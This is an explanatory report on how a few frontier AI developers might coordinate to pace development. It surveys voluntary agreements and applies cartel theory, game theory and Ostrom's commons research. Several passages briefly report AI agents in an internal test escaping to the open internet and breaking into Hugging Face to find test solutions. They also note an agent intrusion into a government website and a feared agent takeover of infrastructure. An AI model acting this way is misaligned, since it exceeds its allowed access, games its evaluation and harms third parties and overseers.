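# Designing institutions for coordination among a few frontier AI developers

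## Who are the frontier AI developers, and what have they agreed so far?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In late 2026 there are about five, all American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose Google DeepMind laboratory builds the Gemini models; Meta; and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of SpaceX. They compete for the same customers, chips and researchers. During 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI said that the whole field should slow down.

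A company that slows down by itself loses ground to its rivals and makes nobody much safer, because the rivals carry on. This is a collective-action problem, since each company gains by not holding back even though all would gain if all held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares it to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each do better by betraying the other, so both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The way out would be a binding agreement, under which a company that broke its promise could not avoid the consequences simply by withdrawing it. By early December 2026 the developers had signed several documents, but as far as the public record shows, none is binding in this sense and none limits how fast anyone may improve a model.

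### Why the list is short, and who is on its edge

Few companies can afford to develop frontier models. Training one takes data centres full of specialised chips, and Axios describes the current buildout as the most expensive infrastructure bet in history, with roughly 40 per cent of the stock market now tied to AI. Leading developers may also find it easier to stay ahead than they once did if their own models speed up their research, since newcomers lack that tool. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code.

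The group has no clear boundary. Nvidia has signed one of the agreements described below, though its main business is selling chips to the others. Microsoft has signed another, as have Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which train general-purpose models of their own. Chinese developers' open-weight models are catching up with the leading models. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it after release.

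There is also no settled threshold for what counts as "frontier". Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) quotes the Australian government's working description, "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability". This is a fair description but a poor legal test, because the cutting edge moves every few months. Whoever sets the threshold also decides which companies have to comply with the rules.

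### Some terms

A safety evaluation tests what a model can do and how it behaves, such as whether it can break into computer systems or help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it pursues goals its developer did not intend (misalignment). Developers run many such tests themselves. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test a developer's models or check its safety practices. They include METR, an American non-profit, and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that works by invitation. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) cites three years of testing frontier models in partnership with industry and says it does not seek to mandate requirements.

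A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run or industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members, with or without government supervision. AI executives often cite the example of FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms in the United States.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. People often confuse it with a pause.

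### From the pause letter to the Frontier Model Forum

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory stopped, and Musk launched xAI the same year. The letter had no mechanism for securing a pause, and nobody had committed to one.

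Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still thinks the idea was wrong for its time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during the pause. He compares it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The view is convenient for the head of a company that kept training, but any pacing agreement also has to answer the question he puts to the letter's supporters about what they would have done with the extra time.

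That July the Biden administration obtained safety promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented the promises as a step towards an executive order and bipartisan legislation. Biden issued the executive order, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress did not pass the legislation while Biden was in office.

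Also in July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for work on frontier safety. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities in their models, and potentially dangerous advances in capability. xAI was not a party. This is the oldest agreement among the rival developers that is still relevant to this report. It covers only warnings, so a member can comply fully and still train models as fast as its chips allow. The Forum announced no penalty for a member that withholds a warning.

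### The summer of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On 4 June, according to Axios, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development.

In July, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the agents exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the open internet and targeted Hugging Face because it might hold solutions to the test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach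 had forced OpenAI to pause its training.

The same summer, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a short statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build technical and political tools for slowing automated AI research if necessary, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. They pointed to the same collective-action problem, in which every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone and no tools exist for slowing down together. The signatories included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist of Meta's AI work; and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

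The signatories' comments, several of which The Decoder quotes, show less consensus than the list suggests. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would stay limited in scope. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist of the smaller laboratory Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanism voluntarily before the government stepped in, which is hard to reconcile with a statement addressed to the government. All of them signed as individuals, without committing their employers to anything.

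### Amodei's three steps

In the essay mentioned above, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the start of the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He called it a mistake to treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but milder ones had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He feared that within six to twelve months a comparable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

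His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can verify its safety practices, report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. A later section explains how these "embedded evaluators" work. Second, frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

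The first step needed nobody else's agreement, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Amodei conceded that some of the most useful kinds of coordination in the second step are "legally challenging" and need government support; antitrust law is the obvious obstacle. The third step is up to states. Only the first step came into force in September, and it lets outsiders see how Anthropic behaves but does not set a pace for development. If Anthropic shut its evaluators out, the consequence would be embarrassment.

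Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported the call for a slower pace, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Altman went further and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on embedded evaluators, the news agency ANI reported that month. Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called them irresponsible.

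### The planned Standards Authority

Hassabis had already called in July for an American organisation, modelled on FINRA, that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. He expected it to need a lot of money, mostly from industry, for expert staff and the computing power for large-scale testing.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Nearly all the details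 about it come from that one report, which relies on unnamed sources.

The fullest retelling is in Chinese, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*. In this account, the Authority would support third-party testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how each company should carry out its existing voluntary commitments, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Department of Commerce, already does some of that testing, but some in the group doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

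Membership is also undecided. The Authority would set the benchmarks that decide which models need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside the first round, though they could come under the standards later if their models crossed the threshold. That gap matters for a pacing agreement because it would leave out Meta, a wealthy company and one of the five. For companies outside, the worry is that three leaders will write rules that latecomers then have to meet. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

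Little has been reported about enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody has set out what powers the Authority would have. The companies first wanted federal oversight, which would have provided some powers, but a draft executive order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李 adds that Huang and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had publicly opposed the idea, and that the White House then told the three companies to reach a consensus within the industry first. The plan still follows FINRA's outline, but so far it lacks the government backstop, a public authority that can step in with legal force when self-regulation fails.

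As of early December, the Authority is most safely described as a plan with a target date. In late September, the working group was still discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, some of whom had not yet been approached. One news aggregator reported in early October that the Authority had launched, but The Information's reporting does not support that.

### The White House Accord

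On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a different document in Washington. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It is the only arrangement so far that includes all five frontier developers.

The document is one page long. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities during training and deployment, give an internal team the authority to verify its controls, submit to an independent external auditor, and put a board committee in charge of the process. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the document uses "should" throughout, and finds no enforcement mechanism or consequences for a company that does not comply. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", while the Speaker of the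 House called it voluntary. Huang signed it two weeks after calling the warnings about AI irresponsible, which suggests that it demands little.

AI Central also claims that every signatory already operated all four layers, so that signing cost them nothing and helped them to write any future law in their own image. The second half of that charge has some basis, since the signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the measures into legislation later. The first half looks overstated in the light of what followed. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and accepted dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement:

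- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for internal controls, including controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "will aim" to have had an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

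If the companies already had all of this, they would hardly need a month or two to set it up. The dates are an improvement because an outsider can now see whether a company has missed one. But the Accord is still "nonbinding", according to the Semafor report reproduced in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Each company answers to its own auditor and board, and nothing in the reported terms entitles Google, for example, to learn what OpenAI's auditor found.

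The task force is the closest thing the Accord has to a supervisor. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that its heads are the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that polices competition and consumer protection. The Commission was then investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over their handling of agent incidents. A company that disregards the Accord would therefore displease an official who can compel its executives to testify on other matters. This gives the task force some leverage, but it depends on the inclinations of one official, the chairman, who has publicly described the laboratories' safety campaign as a way of shutting out competitors.

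### The Paris call

On 9 November Emmanuel Macron convened about fifty participants, including Altman, Amodei and the heads of several governments. Some joined by video. The meeting ended with a text that the Élysée published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch foreign ministry published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

Its promises are broader than those of the Accord. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), developers promise to inform the public about their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them, to build ways to shut the systems down, and to strengthen internal oversight. Companies and governments together promise a common framework for evaluation, a public repository for non-sensitive results, and better early warning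 of serious incidents. Governments are to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm.

BetaKit counts six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US treasury secretary attended. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported the next day that the French safety group CeSIA had complained that the call lacks teeth.

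| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they promised | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | To share information on threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities | No announced penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Anthropic; OpenAI has pledged to match it | Continuing, employee-like access for outside evaluators | Bad publicity |
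| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic; wider membership undecided | Nothing yet | Powers undecided |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, a verification team, an external auditor and a board committee, with dates from 31 December | No stated consequence |
| Paris call, 9 November 2026 | Ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic; six governments | Disclosure, independent evaluation, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | No sanctions |

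Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every row. An agreement on pace would also need to include at least Google, Meta and xAI, and the only text that all five have signed is the least demanding.

The day after the Paris meeting, the Australian government announced that it would legislate many of the same duties, including independent evaluation, security controls and rapid incident reporting, for every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia. The same day, it released a review prompted by an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into an Australian government health website. A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties". Piper Alderman cautions that there is no draft bill, start date or threshold for who is covered yet. If Parliament passes the law, a developer could escape these duties only by leaving the Australian market.

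## When does it pay a developer to keep an agreement?

Suppose two frontier developers, A and B, agree not to start a larger training run until outside testers have cleared their latest models. No court will enforce the agreement. Every quarter, each company decides whether to keep it or quietly break it, considering only its own gain. The table uses invented numbers to show what each would earn in a quarter.

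| | B keeps | B breaks |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 10 |
| A breaks | A gets 10, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A gains by breaking the agreement whether or not B keeps it. A gets 10 instead of 6 if B keeps it, and 2 instead of 0 if B breaks it. B faces the same choice, so if the companies met only once, both would break the agreement and get 2 each, although each would get 6 if both kept it.

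### Meeting again every quarter

Developers face the same choice every quarter, so developer A can make developer B's future earnings depend on what B does today. Under the simplest threat, each developer keeps the agreement until it discovers a breach, then abandons it permanently.

Let t be a company's payoff from breaking the agreement while the other company keeps it, c its payoff when both keep it, and p its payoff after the agreement has collapsed. The discount factor d is the value today of one unit of money that arrives a quarter from now. The detection lag L is the number of quarters in which a company that breaks the agreement collects t before its rival reacts.

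Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

c + dc + d²c + … = c / (1 − d).

Breaking it brings t for L quarters and p in every quarter after that, which is worth

t(1 − d^L) / (1 − d) + p·d^L / (1 − d).

Keeping pays if the value of keeping is at least as large as the value of breaking. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives c ≥ t − d^L(t − p), which rearranges to

d^L ≥ (t − c) / (t − p).

The right-hand side compares the gain from breaking the agreement with the fall from t to p after discovery. The left-hand side shrinks with every quarter that the breach stays hidden, because a later punishment counts for less today. Overgaard and Møllgaard (2005), in *Information Exchange, Market Transparency and Dynamic Oligopoly*, derive the same condition for firms that collude against their customers. They were writing for competition authorities, who want such agreements to fail and so welcome a long detection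 lag.

With the invented payoffs, the threshold is (10 − 6) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. If d is 0.9 a quarter, then 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and to the seventh is 0.48, so keeping the agreement is the better choice as long as rivals discover a breach within six quarters. The total discounted payoff is 60 for keeping the agreement, 57.5 for a breach that stays hidden for six quarters, and 61.7 for one that stays hidden for seven.

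The six-quarter limit assumes that the contest goes on indefinitely. Suppose instead that each quarter carries a 20 per cent chance that the contest ends permanently, stopping all these payoffs. The effective discount factor falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its square is 0.52 and its cube 0.37, so the tolerable lag drops to two quarters. Frontier training runs can take months, so two quarters could easily pass before rivals learned of a breach if they found out only when the resulting model went on sale. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) likewise argues that very rapid progress makes the contest more like a game that the companies play only once.

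Rivals may also never discover a breach. In a second version of the model, Overgaard and Møllgaard assume that rivals have some probability of catching a breach in the quarter it happens and otherwise miss it. With the payoffs above, a company with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps the agreement if that probability is at least 11 per cent. For a company with a discount factor of 0.72, the probability must be at least 39 per cent.

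An agreement is harder to sustain when more companies join it. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, set out the standard case of a price-fixing cartel with n equal members. A member that cheats captures the whole market for one period, after which everyone's cartel profits vanish, while a loyal member earns 1/n of the profits in every period. Loyalty then pays only if the discount factor is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three firms, 0.75 for four and 0.83 for six. At a discount factor of 0.72, an agreement would hold among three firms but not four. These thresholds are probably too strict for AI, because a developer that cheated would be very unlikely to capture the whole market in a quarter. The effect of group size still matters, because the planned Standards Authority would start with three companies and the White House Accord has six.

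### When the company in breach can win

The calculation above assumes that the end of the contest favours no developer. Its most serious omission is that a developer might break the agreement in order to end the contest in its own favour, by building a system so capable that rivals could never catch up. Rivals would then have no later quarter in which to punish it.

A prize for the winner can make keeping the agreement unprofitable. Suppose the prize is worth 70, another invented number. If the contest ends while one company is secretly in breach, that company wins; otherwise the two have equal chances. With a 20 per cent chance of an ending each quarter, the prize adds 14 a quarter to the payoff from breaking in secret and 7 to each of the other two payoffs. So t, c and p become 24, 13 and 9, and the threshold rises to 11/15, or about 0.73. The effective discount factor is still 0.72, just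 below the threshold, so keeping the agreement no longer pays even if rivals discover a breach after a single quarter. The prize is less than a company would have earned from three years of keeping the original agreement.

Certain victory is an extreme assumption, but a larger prize would produce the same result with a smaller advantage. Whether AI development has a finish line is disputed. Askell and colleagues call the case for one speculative and think the contest may be a perpetual race to stay ahead, in which punishment would remain possible. But a chief executive who privately believes in a finish line will still discount the threat of punishment.

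The model also assumes that companies are equally patient, whereas in practice an agreement lasts only if the least patient company is patient enough to keep it. It assumes constant payoffs too, but Rotemberg and Saloner found that the temptation to break an agreement is often greatest when demand is high, which for AI would mean during a boom. The condition also leaves out the payoff of 0 for a company that keeps the agreement while its rival breaks it, although a board may fear that outcome most when it decides whether to sign.

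### Secret breaches and false alarms

In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, a study of markets with few sellers, Stigler (1964) took it as an axiom that an agreement needs enforcement if anyone could profit by breaking it. He argued that enforcement consists mainly of detection, because a secret price cut gives the seller no advantage once rivals discover and match it.

Sellers cannot see one another's invoices, so in Stigler's account they watch their customers for signs of secret discounts. A discount that works moves business from one seller to another, but some customers switch anyway, so each seller has to judge whether it has lost more of them than chance would explain. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to playing against someone whose die may be loaded. Losing 20 rounds out of 50 when chance predicts 15 could be bad luck, but losing 400 out of 1,000 at the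 same odds is hard to explain that way.

A forbidden training run would not cause customers to switch developers until the model went on sale, so rivals could not use switching to detect the run in the months when that would be most useful. Stigler's calculation of the risk of leaks applies better to training runs. If a rival has a 1 per cent chance of learning of each secret discount, a seller that gives 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance of exposure, and one that gives 1,000 is almost certain to be found out. A training run known to 100 employees and suppliers would also have a 63 per cent chance of exposure if each were independently 1 per cent likely to reveal it.

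Stigler also saw that when cheating is hard to detect, conspirators have to set a price only slightly above the competitive one, so that cheating gains little, or limit the agreement to matters they can police. Overgaard and Møllgaard likewise note that firms too impatient for full collusion can sometimes sustain a partial form. For AI developers, this favours a narrow promise that outsiders can check over a broad one that they cannot. A small group also helps, because in Stigler's model the total gain from secret cheating grows roughly in proportion to the number of rivals the cheat can take business from, which is five in a group of six but two in a group of three.

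Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models how firms can sustain an agreement when they can't tell cheating from bad luck. The firms see only the market price, which falls when a firm overproduces but also when demand is weak. They agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then resume the agreement.

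Firms in this model still punish each other even though none of them ever cheats. Each firm can work out that weak demand caused the low price, but it joins the price war anyway. If the firms did not respond to the low price, overproduction would carry no risk next time and the agreement would break down.

Developers would have similar trouble interpreting the evidence. A rival that releases a surprisingly good model may have carried out a forbidden training run or found a better algorithm. A rule of this kind might suspend the agreement for six months after any leap in capability above a set size. Unlike a price war, which only reduces profits, six months of unrestrained development would produce more capable models that nobody can uninvent. The public would bear much of the risk from the suspension, even if no developer had broken the agreement.

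The model also requires two conditions that AI does not meet. First, the industry must be stable enough for firms to know what to expect of one another, but AI changes too fast for that. Second, firms must have no way to single out a suspect, which is why the punishment falls on all of them. AI developers could penalize one company instead, which would avoid setting off a general race. A later section discusses possible penalties.

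### How long cartels last

Cartels provide the largest body of evidence on rivals who made agreements they could not enforce in court. Even legal cartels, such as many international ones before the Second World War, usually had no outside party to enforce their terms. Levenstein and Suslow reviewed several dozen studies of cartels. The average cartel lasted between 3.7 and 10 years depending on the sample, and the median across a wide range of studies was five to six years.

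These figures combine cartels that collapsed quickly with cartels that lasted for years. In a sample of 42 international cartels from the 1990s, a large group lasted only a year and about twice as many lasted between four and six years. An attempt to fix the price of aluminium phosphide, a fumigant, ran from January to November 1990 and failed because one major producer would not cooperate. A cartel in sorbates, which preserve food, lasted from 1979 to 1997. The sample with the highest average duration, ten years, consists of Japanese export cartels that the state actively supported.

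All these numbers come from detected cartels. According to *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide*, authorities ever uncover between 10 and 33 per cent of cartels by most estimates. The undetected ones may have lasted for longer or shorter periods.

Cheating matters less than the theory suggests. Levenstein and Suslow conclude that cartels fail most often because new firms enter the market or because members cannot agree on new terms when conditions change. Members of successful cartels put effort into monitoring one another, through regular reports or joint sales agencies, and they avoid price wars where they can. Many of these cartels also leave policy to senior executives and day-to-day monitoring to managers below them.

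Levenstein and Suslow's later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), found that cartels with a plan for handling swings in demand were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. It concluded that "cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Retaliation may be a symptom of instability as much as a cause, but the finding is hard to reconcile with Green and Porter's account of price wars as a routine part of sustaining a cartel. The study also found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. For AI, this suggests watching for developers that are short of money or falling behind.

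The evidence is mixed on whether cartels with fewer members last longer. Of the American cartels that Richard Posner studied, 52 per cent of those with ten or fewer members lasted six years or more, compared with 64 per cent of the larger ones. Other studies in the review found that cartels lasted longer in concentrated industries. Among modern international cartels, every one with more than about half a dozen members relied on an industry association or a government to organise it. Judging by numbers alone, three to six developers could probably manage without such help.

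Entry and renegotiation look more worrying. The cost of chips keeps most newcomers out, but Chinese open-weight models already limit how much a pact among American companies could slow the field. A threshold that made sense in January may also need revising by June, and each revision gives some member a chance to hold out. Members of a price cartel collect higher profits every quarter, whereas much of the gain from pacing is a lower chance of disaster, which the companies share with everybody else and do not all value equally. However, a pacing agreement might not need to last long. Two years would be short for a price cartel but could be enough for some of the safety work that pacing is meant to allow.

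### A race in which knowledge raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the danger of AI a more central role than the models so far. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causes a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

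A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind which of them wins, and at 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with enmity set to 1 and µ set to 5. With µ at 5, raw capability can count for up to five times as much as dropping every precaution. These values and the resulting percentages are illustrative.

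| What each team knows | Three teams | Six teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 17% |
| Its own capability only | 5% | 29% |
| Every team's capability | 26% | 44% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. When all capabilities are public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. Halving the enmity cuts the chance of disaster for six teams in the bottom row from 44 to 25 per cent.

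Armstrong and colleagues find exceptions to this result, as public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when capability matters little and enmity is low. Their model also describes a single sprint with one winner, in which safety always slows a team down and the teams have no agreement to keep.

Real developers fall between the lower two rows of the table, since they can test one another's released models but not the unreleased ones. A monitor who told each company how far the others had got would move them towards the bottom row. Enforcing an agreement requires knowing whether a rival has kept the rules, not how close it is to winning, but in practice the two are hard to separate because the size of a training run reveals something about both. Keeping everything secret would not solve the problem, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge, because secrecy makes it harder to build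 the trust that an agreement needs.

### Five factors that make cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, start from a table like the one at the head of this section. They ask when a company should cooperate in a single round if it thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. With the original payoffs, it never should, however high q is. But if a company breaks the agreement while the other keeps it, lost customers, lawsuits or penalties might cut its payoff from 10 to 5. Keeping the agreement then yields 6q on average and breaking it yields 5q + 2(1 − q), so keeping it is better if q is above two-thirds. If the payoff when both break it also falls from 2 to 1, q only has to be above one half.

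Askell and colleagues derive five factors from this reasoning. Companies are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another more (a higher q), when they gain more by all cooperating, when a company that cooperates alone loses less, when a company that exploits the others gains less, and when everyone loses more from a general breakdown in cooperation.

For AI developers, that last factor has probably changed the most. Since the Hugging Face break-in, executives have described an uncontrolled race as a danger to themselves as well as to the public, and Axios quotes Altman calling pacing "in everyone's interest". Such statements are easy to make, and Nvidia's chief executive disagrees. Still, a shared fear of breakdown reduces the trust an agreement needs.

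Trust between developers can grow or collapse in steps. When one developer visibly shows good faith, another may respond in kind. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators is a small example. Accusations that the leading developers are forming a cartel erode trust, and so does any suspicion that a company is calling for restraint because it is behind.

A company that keeps an agreement while a rival breaks it stands to lose more if it depends on selling a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on this far more than Google and Meta, which also have advertising income. Letting a company suspend its compliance as soon as it has proof of a rival's breach would reduce these losses, but only if the proof came quickly.

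The temptation to exploit others' restraint is the least favourable to cooperation of the five factors. Askell and colleagues expect close competitors to find it harder to cooperate, because a small increase in speed can change who leads. They cite OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first. This would reduce the value of a last-minute sprint, but OpenAI made the promise alone and kept the right to decide when it applied.

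They also warn that cooperation comes in degrees, and that a company that underestimates a risk may fall short without intending to. If the terms are open to argument, its rivals cannot tell whether it has breached them, and their threat to respond loses its force. A limit on the computing power used in a single training run would be much easier for them to check than the Accord's call for internal controls.

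## What did Ostrom find about groups that govern themselves?

The models in the previous section assume the rules of the contest are fixed. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom asked how people who share a resource come to write their own rules, and why some of those rules last for centuries. She studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries, pastures and irrigation water, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the others.

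### The tragedy of the commons and its two remedies

In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers of the journal *Science* to picture a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal gets all the profit from it but bears only part of the damage to the grass. So every herder keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. He meant the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, and other writers soon applied it to acid rain, urban crime and overspending by the US Congress.

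Many scholars concluded that only an outside power could prevent the tragedy of the commons. Some wanted the state to control the resource, while others wanted it to divide the resource into private property and leave the owners to look after their shares. Each camp described its remedy as the "only way". Ostrom pointed out that they could not both be right, and that both assumed the users were helpless.

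Ostrom uses a small game to argue against relying on a regulator. Two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A regulator who always judges correctly and fines every overgrazer 2 makes restraint the better choice. But if the regulator judges each herder correctly only 70 per cent of the time, it sometimes fines the innocent and misses the guilty, and each herder again does better by overgrazing. Both end up worse off than with no regulator, because they still ruin the pasture and now pay fines as well. With a fine of this size, the regulator has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time. Herders who use the same meadow every year may well know more about who is overgrazing than a distant official does.

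Private ownership has its own difficulties. If rain falls on one half of the meadow this year and the other half next year, dividing the meadow between two herders can impoverish both. Fish and groundwater move across property boundaries.

Ostrom's third option was for the herders to negotiate their own contract and share the cost of enforcing it. She did not expect this to work everywhere, and acknowledged in *Reformulating the Commons* that tropical deforestation and the collapse of the California sardine fishery fit the gloomy theory.

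### Comparing the cases

Anthropologists, historians, economists and engineers had already described many shared resources, but they seldom read work outside their own fields. One of Ostrom's colleagues compiled a bibliography that grew from nearly 1,000 cases to almost 5,000. Her team selected studies that were based on long fieldwork and reported the structure of the resource, the behaviour of its users, their rules and the results. *Governing the Commons* compares a much smaller set. Its summary table has 14 entries, of which Ostrom classed six as robust, three as fragile and five as failures.

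The rules themselves varied too much to explain why some groups had lasted. Japanese villages gave rights to households, for instance, while Spanish irrigators attached them to plots of land. Ostrom looked for features that the lasting systems had in common despite these differences, and arrived at eight design principles:

1. The group knows who may use the resource and where the resource ends. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save.
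2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people contribute is in line with what they take. In the Spanish systems, the farmers who receive the most water pay the largest share of the fees.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them. They see how the rules work in practice and can adapt them when conditions change.
4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and they either answer to the users or are users themselves. People are reluctant to hold back without some evidence that others are doing the same.
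5. Sanctions are graduated, which means that penalties start small and rise with the seriousness and repetition of breaches. A heavy fine on someone who usually complies can cause resentment and make him less willing to comply in future.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally. Even a rule that everyone must send one person to clean the canal for a day leaves room for argument over whether a child counts or whether four hours is a day.
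7. The government accepts the group's right to make its own rules. If it does not, a member who dislikes a rule can ask officials to overturn it.
8. Large systems have several layers of organisation, with small groups running their own affairs inside bigger ones. Farmers on a side channel face different problems from those who maintain the main dam.

### Valencia's canals and water court

In 1435, 84 farmers who took water from two canals near Valencia met to approve written rules. The rules covered who had a right to water, how to share it in dry years, who maintained the canals and what fines rule-breakers would pay. Some were already centuries old, and farmers were still meeting to revise them when Ostrom wrote.

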